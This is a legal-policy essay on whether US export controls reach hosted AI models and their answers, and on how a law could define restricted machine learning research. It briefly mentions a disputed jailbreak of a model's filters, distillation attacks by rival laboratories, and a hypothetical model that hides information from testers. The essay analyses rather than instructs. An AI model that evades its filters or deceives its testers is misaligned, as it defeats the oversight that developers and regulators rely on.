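Rozenshtein proposed a second theory, in which the exports are the model's answers. An answer can be technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use an item covered by the EAR. The intrusion software rules offer some support for this theory, since 4E001.c covers an unpublished explanation of how to develop an exploit. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user such an explanation, a release would be easy to show because the user would have read it.

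But the theory covers only a small share of what people ask a model. A recipe or a translation has no connection with a listed item. Some answers about exploits would also fall outside the theory, because the list exempts technology shared to get a flaw fixed and does not include exploit code. An is-informed letter can extend controls to unlisted items, but Lutnick's did not mention outputs or identify the items they would help someone make. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the answers did not yet exist when Lutnick wrote, so he could have controlled at most potential access to them.

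Rozenshtein concludes that this theory could support a ban on all foreign use only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

The letter makes most sense if giving someone access to the model counts as an export. For foreign users inside the United States, Commerce would have to show a "release", meaning that using the model revealed technology or source code to them. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. For users abroad, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic sent the model out of the country, but Anthropic sent them only the model's answers.

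BIS's past advice also counts against the access theory. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the agency said that letting foreigners use software on a remote server is not an export if they receive no code or controlled technology. Companies relied on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

Commerce's best reply could be that giving customers access to a model amounts to giving them the technology if they can extract the valuable part through its answers. In distillation, a rival laboratory can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, giving it many of the first model's abilities. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, were doing this to its models.

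The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to object code, the compiled form of a program, which the deemed export rule does not cover. A skilled engineer can often reconstruct something close to the source code from object code, but the process is slow and difficult. The essay argues that if that possibility does not turn a transfer of object code into a deemed export, the possibility of distillation should not turn access to a model into one.

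The analogy works well for foreign users in the United States but less well for those abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. The cloud opinions are the stronger argument for users abroad. The distillation argument has further problems. Distillation produces a new model with different weights, so it copies what the original can do without revealing how the developer built it. It also takes a very large number of queries, which could justify limits on bulk use or a ban on particular laboratories, but hardly a ban on ordinary use by individuals.

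On the available evidence, the access theory is the weakest of the three readings of existing law, but it is the only one that matches the letter's full scope.

### The defence that Anthropic had published the software

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on section 734.7, the exclusion for published technology and software, because anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

This defence fails for the weights, because Anthropic kept them private. It works better against the access theory. If using Fable 5 reveals its technology, Anthropic had revealed it to anyone in the world who wanted an account, and if using it reveals nothing, there was no release. Commerce would have to argue that access reveals enough to be an export but not enough to be publication. That argument might work if Anthropic's terms barred customers from passing on the model's answers. The defence would not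 help with Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners.

### The Legion lawsuit, the pending bill and the November rule

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington, in a case that might have settled some of these questions. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it had built into its product, and argued that the order went beyond the 2018 act. It also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from controls under a separate emergency powers statute.

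The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left Legion with little for a judge to remedy. No ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the power to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this authority. The bill is reasonable but modest evidence for that view, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency already claims.

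BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know the data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much computing the chips can do. The requirement applies to shipping the chips, which is plainly an export, so BIS did not have to decide whether renting them out remotely is also an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concluded that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. Whether foreign access to a hosted model is an export therefore remains unsettled.

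### How each definition would treat a training method

The four attempts can be compared by asking how each would apply to the invented company's secret method for cheaper training.

| What Commerce defined | How an exporter could tell whether it applied | Would it cover the secret method? |
|---|---|---|
| Research fields (2018) | By judging what the work is about | Yes, if BIS had controlled neural networks as a field |
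| A program's functions (2020) | By checking the program against four criteria | No, the entry covers one kind of imaging software |
| Weights above a threshold (2025) | By counting training operations | No, the entry covered the weights and not the know-how behind them |
| Two named models (2026) | By receiving a letter | No, the letter covered only the models |

Only the list of fields would have covered research methods, and BIS never turned it into a control. The other three were easier to apply because each identified an existing product or file, but each had a different weakness. Developers could avoid the 2020 entry by changing one feature. The 2025 entry depended on a number that would become less meaningful as methods improved. The 2026 letter to Anthropic named the models it covered, but other companies could not tell what would lead BIS to send them one, and naming the models did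 not clarify what counted as exporting them.

The letter did show that BIS can act against a single company without a published rule, and Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Those tools may suit a training method better than they suited Fable 5. An unpublished method is normally EAR99 technology, and section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the EAR. If BIS found a sufficient risk that a method would reach a foreign military intelligence service, it could inform the company that sharing the method required a licence. Access would not be in dispute either, because an engineer who explains a method to a foreign colleague has clearly released it.

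## Drafting and testing a definition of controlled machine learning research

BIS could use a private letter to stop a company from sharing its secret training method with foreign colleagues, but the company could keep using the method to build more capable models. Limiting how capable models become, and not just which countries get them, requires a different kind of rule. The drafter has to decide which activity the rule governs, what its definition depends on, which private exchanges remain unrestricted, and who settles doubtful cases and revises the text.

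### Transfer, publication or the research itself

The EAR govern transfer, so an American company may need a licence to pass information to certain people but not to use it at home or, in most cases, to publish it. This suits a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but it does little to hold back a dangerous capability, because a company can train a dangerous model in its own data centre without exporting anything.

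The exclusion for published information makes the problem worse. Only the hypothetical company benefits from its cheaper training method while the method is secret, but once the company publishes it, every developer can benefit and the EAR no longer apply. A limit on capability would have to treat publishing the method as more serious than keeping it secret. A drafter who copied section 734.7 into such a limit would let developers escape it by publishing the advances it was meant to prevent.

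A rule against publication would close that loophole, but it would raise the same First Amendment problems as the encryption rules, and the company could still use the method. To prevent that use, the rule has to govern the research.

Rules on research are harder to apply than rules on transfer. Information has to exist before anyone can transfer it, so an officer can compare it with a definition based on what it does. Researchers planning an experiment can state its topic and purpose, but they do not yet know whether a new technique will save two thirds of the computation, 2% or nothing. A rule on research therefore has to depend largely on topic or purpose, and the EAR mostly avoid using either as a test.

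### How a better method weakens a cap on training

Suppose a law bans any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and a company finds a way to train models with a third of the computation. A model that used to take 3 × 10^26 operations would then take 10^26, so the company could legally train a model that the law used to prohibit.

The regulator could respond by lowering the cap to a third of 10^26, or about 3.3 × 10^25, but only if it knew that the method existed. The lower cap would also be unfair to developers without the method, who could train with only a third of the computation they were allowed before.

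Savings from different methods can also multiply together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, the invented method saves about as much computation as a year of ordinary progress. The paper also cites an estimate that the transformer architecture, used in most language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

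| Improvement in methods | What 10^26 operations can do, measured in operations under the old methods | Cap needed to keep capability where it was |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| The one-third method | 3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| One innovation as large as the transformer | 7.2 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Five years of threefold annual progress | 2.4 × 10^28 | 4.1 × 10^23 |

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and let people keep up to 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, without monitoring. By their calculation, 16 such chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. With a training method that needs one-third as many operations, the same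 chips could produce an equally good model in eight months. They fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train such a model, and they do not think governments should monitor those computers.

The arithmetic is a good argument that a fixed cap loses its effect as methods improve. It is weaker evidence that methods would keep improving at the same pace under a cap, because researchers need computing power to test whether a new method works on large models.

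### The comparison with nuclear weapons information

The closest American precedent for controlling research results is the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons data, which Scher and colleagues use as a model for their research controls. The rule suits AI better than ordinary classification because it also covers the work of private companies, which do much of the leading research. Scher and colleagues also cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets agencies forbid an inventor from disclosing or even using an invention described in a patent application.

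They also believe that a country outside the agreement that built one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Sanders and Casar's summary of their 2026 bill to ban superintelligence, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, similarly likens the bill's maximum sentence of 20 years in prison to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

But even if the dangers are comparable, the information differs. Someone who learns how to design a bomb still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. AI developers similarly need advanced chips, but each better training method reduces the number they need. Training methods also have far more civilian uses than bomb designs, since the same method can improve a medical assistant and a cyberweapon. And when Congress passed the original act in 1946, most of the important data had come from a secret government project.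 Machine learning know-how is already spread across companies and universities in many countries, a difficulty Scher and colleagues acknowledge, so a nuclear-style law for AI could cover only new results.

### The case against controlling algorithms

In a 2020 paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, Carrick Flynn argued that new export controls on general-purpose AI software were unlikely to succeed. Cremean argued similarly in 2025 that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that agencies had declined to impose substantial ones for this reason. Many basic algorithms are open source, which complicates control. Export controls also took their approach from efforts to stop the spread of weapons, and that approach often works badly for commercial products with wide benefits. Cremean thought that any future controls should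 be narrow, but that officials should keep reviewing the question as the technology changes.

Part of Flynn and Cremean's case about export controls also applies to a limit on research. If other laboratories are likely to discover the same method, a ban in one country only delays it. Scher and colleagues accept this, and estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Their agreement would therefore start with the United States and China and then expand to other countries.

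The AI researcher Gary Marcus raised a similar objection to the 2026 bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, even one lasting several years, and supported a federal AI agency, but he opposed a "permanent, unilateral ban". He wrote on the day the sponsors announced the bill, before they released its full text, so his criticism concerns the announced policy and not the wording of the definitions.

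Restricting research also has drawbacks that export controls mostly avoid. Scher and colleagues admit that it is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They expect their agreement to prevent some useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. But they argue that a small group in control of superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, and that capability will keep rising unless governments limit both computing power and algorithms. The second claim follows from the arithmetic, but the first depends on how likely superintelligence is and who would control it. A reader who doubts their forecast could reasonably prefer to lower the cap on computing power periodically and leave research unrestricted.

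### The Corson panel's four criteria

In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson took a position between these two. It recommended that university research, basic or applied, should have no restrictions unless the technology met all of four criteria:

1. The technology is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
2. It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves techniques of process or production.
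3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military advantage.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other possible sources are friendly nations with equally secure controls.

Machine learning meets the first criterion because a company can use a new training method in its next model. Training methods also meet the second criterion because they are production techniques for a dual-use product. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, usually does not meet the second criterion.

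The third criterion is harder to judge, even with China in place of the Soviet Union. A method worth a year of progress would help a rival short of chips, but the government would still have to show that the rival's military would benefit soon.

Most research fails the fourth criterion because China is also a major source of it. Scher and colleagues note that the paper on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors. A secret method that only one American company knew could meet the criterion until someone elsewhere discovered it. But the panel was writing about universities, so its criteria apply to company research only by analogy.

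The fourth criterion also depends on the purpose of the control. A control meant to keep technology from a rival has little point if the rival can get the technology elsewhere. But if the aim is to keep everyone below a certain level of capability, other sources are a reason to seek an international agreement. The panel's criteria therefore cannot settle whether to limit AI research worldwide, though the first two would help keep such a limit narrow.

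### The definition in the 2025 draft agreement

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human cognitive performance that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Article VIII then restricts research that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or undermine verification of the agreement. It says such research includes:

- improvements in training general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing resources needed;
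- ways of training that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, or that are designed to evade the limits on computation;
- advances in making AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The article permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general capabilities. A technical body would divide restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they would have to prevent. Countries would also have to avoid funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. This resolves the conflict over publication, because publishing a prohibited result would be a breach instead of being exempt.

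Scher and colleagues say they want the restrictions to be narrow, though perhaps "somewhat broad within AI". The main weakness of their definition is that it doesn't quantify "significantly" and "dramatically". A method that cuts computation to a third would probably count, but one that saves 10% probably would not. Yet eleven independent savings of 10% together reduce computation more than threefold. A threshold for each result would therefore allow the same progress in small steps, while a definition without a threshold would restrict almost all research on training.

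The article's examples refer to training methods, so they may also omit important progress in inference, which is the use of a model after training. According to the authors' notes, the ban would need to cover inference algorithms. For example, a technique could make a finished model reason better without changing its weights. The article's general wording about advancing toward superintelligence might cover such a technique, but researchers would have to guess.

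Enforcement would go well beyond export licensing. Officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The paper considers this feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

### The definitions in the 2026 bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. They aim to stop companies from building machines that people cannot control, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The bill mainly restricts AI systems rather than the information researchers produce.

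The sponsors' summary of 3 September defined superintelligence as a system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also included any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The version introduced three weeks later seems to set a higher bar. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first part of the definition as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also reports that a system would have to exceed human ability.

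The bill would also pause work on "advanced" systems, which its sponsors define as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. According to Stan, the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, after which companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems. The one-third method would weaken this limit as it would any other cap.

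The bill separately bans systems with "precursor" characteristics, regardless of computation. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them.

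Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would ban today's leading models. The sponsors said that current models can automate research to build smarter AI. The objection is strong because a company would apparently have to abandon such a model permanently, even though the bill presents its restriction on advanced AI as a temporary pause. Supporters might accept that result. A safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the bill told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

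The bill's approach avoids one problem with controlling research because officials can test a finished system for a listed ability. But by the time a system can automate research, its developer has already discovered the methods that made it possible, and will still know them if the system is destroyed.

### What could take the place of the listed item

The EAR usually control know-how through its connection to a listed product. A rule on machine learning research would need an equivalent of the listed product, and there are at least four candidates.

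The government could list the class of models trained with more than a certain number of operations, as the 2025 entry for model weights did, and control the know-how for developing them. But a method that works for both small and large models would probably not be "required" for the listed class.

The list could instead cover models with a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack without help. This is closer to what people fear, but officials need a reliable test for the ability, and developers may not know which ability a method will produce until they have used it.

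The rule could cover any method that cuts the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a standard test by, say, half, which would include the one-third method. This definition would work for controlling transfer or publication, but not for deciding in advance who may run an experiment, because the saving can't be measured until the experiment has been run. A developer could also avoid the rule by dividing a large saving into several smaller ones that each fall below the threshold.

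The MIRI draft would let developers use only approved techniques in training runs above 10^22 operations. An inspector could then compare a run with the approved list without judging every paper or conversation. An unapproved technique would be harmless, for practical purposes, as long as nobody used it in a monitored run, except that a sufficiently good one might produce a dangerous model below the monitoring threshold. The approved list would therefore have to be combined with a threshold that fell over time.

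The last option most closely resembles how export controls use a listed item, because it ties information to a specific activity that officials can inspect. It also leaves most scientific discussion unrestricted. However, it controls the use of a method, so it would not stop people from discovering the method and spreading it.

### Private exchanges that should stay free

The 2013 control on intrusion software allowed publication but restricted some private warnings about security flaws. Drafters of a rule on machine learning research could make the same mistake. A tester who finds that a model can help design a pathogen should be able to tell the developer how, without publishing the details or waiting for a licence.

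Wassenaar's 2017 exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response are a useful model because they depend on who receives the information and why. An equivalent for AI could read as follows.

> *Illustration:* This rule does not apply to identifying, reporting or analysing dangerous behaviour in an AI model, if the information goes only to those responsible for reducing the danger and they use it only for that purpose.

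The word "identifying" matters if the rule governs research, because an exemption that covered only the report would leave the tester's experiments illegal.

Machine learning creates two further difficulties. When anyone can download a model's weights, the original developer cannot fix the copies, so the people who need the warning may include cloud companies, other developers and government testers. A report explaining a danger can also be useful to a developer for purposes other than addressing it. If a short extra round of training brings out a model's hidden ability to break into computers, the same training may improve the model's programming. The limit on purpose is meant to prevent the developer from using the report this way, but officials would struggle to prove what prompted a later improvement.

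Article IX of the MIRI draft would require each country to set up a secure way to report and contain restricted methods discovered by accident. It does not state whether people who report a discovery are safe from punishment, and without that assurance many researchers would have good reason not to report.

### Who settles doubtful cases and revises the text

Researchers need a way to find out in advance whether a project is legal, especially if they could go to prison for getting it wrong. Reason notes that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A scientist who knew that a project might be covered and went ahead without checking could therefore be prosecuted.

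Under the MIRI draft, the technical body's Research Controls division would answer researchers' questions and interpret the boundaries of controlled research, but the article sets no deadline for answers. Every country in the agreement would have a representative in the division, so an American company that asked about a secret method might have to describe it to officials from rival countries. MIRI acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information.

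The definition also has to change as research does. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council, initially consisting of the United States and China, approved it, and either country could veto it. This would allow a fast response to a new method, but one country could also stop a bad definition from being corrected, as any member can under Wassenaar's consensus rule.

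Congress could keep more control over the definition. S. 2938, a Senate bill to create a federal AI testing programme, defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to a summary by Congress Docket, the Secretary of Energy could adopt a different definition with Congress's approval. Requiring approval gives elected legislators a say, but it could take too long if a new method made the threshold less effective within months.

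A drafter could reasonably let officials narrow the rule or issue an exemption without a vote, but require one for any permanent expansion. The advice of the National Academy of Sciences' Corson panel would also help. The panel recommended that a central body of scientific experts weigh the benefits and drawbacks of openness, and that the government regularly count the restrictions it placed on research. Such a count would show whether a supposedly narrow rule was expanding.

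### Two trial clauses

The choice of what to control matters most when someone has to apply the definition. These two clauses are invented. Both govern research, sharing and publication, so they differ only in what their definitions depend on.

> *Illustration, topic clause:* No one may conduct, share or publish research on improving the training of general-purpose AI models without a licence.

A model-class clause could read: "No one may, without a licence, conduct, share or publish research that produces technology required for the development of a listed model. A listed model is a general-purpose AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations."

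"Required" has its EAR meaning, so the model-class clause covers only technology peculiarly responsible for reaching or exceeding the threshold. Both clauses are meant to keep a cap of 10^26 operations effective without obstructing safety work.

The table applies them to five invented outputs. The scaling study measures how existing models improve with more computation. The interpretability result identifies activity inside a model that occurs when the model hides information from testers. The private report explains how a short extra round of training brings out a dangerous ability. An optimiser is the part of a training program that determines how to adjust the weights. The one in the table reduces computation by 10% for models of every size, and a university group wants to post it online.

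| Output | Should the rule cover it? | Topic clause | Model-class clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one-third method | Yes | Covers it | Misses it |
| The scaling study | No | Wrongly covers it | Leaves it free |
| The interpretability result | No | Leaves it free, but wrongly covers research on using it to train a more honest model | Leaves it free |
| The private report | No | Wrongly covers it | Leaves it free |
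| The published optimiser | Yes | Covers it | Misses it |

The topic clause covers both advances that would weaken the cap, but it also restricts work that would make AI safer. The model-class clause restricts none of the safety work but misses both advances, because they help with models of every size. It would cover little except techniques that developers need only near the threshold. If this clause also included the EAR's exclusion for published information, the university group would have a second reason to ignore it.

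Some of the topic clause's errors are easy to correct. The exemption for dangerous behaviour would exclude the private report from control. Changing "improving the training" to "reducing the computation needed for training, or increasing capabilities" would exclude most research on honesty. The clause would also have to exclude methods that were public before it took effect. Otherwise, a professor might need a licence to teach an ordinary machine learning course.

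The scaling study is harder to classify. A regulator would want to read it before setting a cap, because it shows what a given number of operations can achieve. But a similar study might also show that developers had been using too little data for the size of their models, and correcting that would save computation. A single paragraph of the results may determine whether such a study counts as a measurement or a better training method.

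The model-class clause is harder to repair. If it covered all technology "used" to develop a listed model, it would cover the one-third method and the optimiser, but also linear algebra. BIS dropped its 2015 definition of "peculiarly responsible" after similar complaints about breadth. Replacing the operation count with a test of hacking ability could bring the one-third method under the clause, but only for a developer whose model needed the method to pass the test. The change would also bring in the private report, because the extra training would now be peculiarly responsible for the controlled ability, just as an explanation of an exploit was for intrusion software. The clause would then need the same exemption as the topic clause, and whether it covered the one-third method would still depend on how many chips the developer owned.
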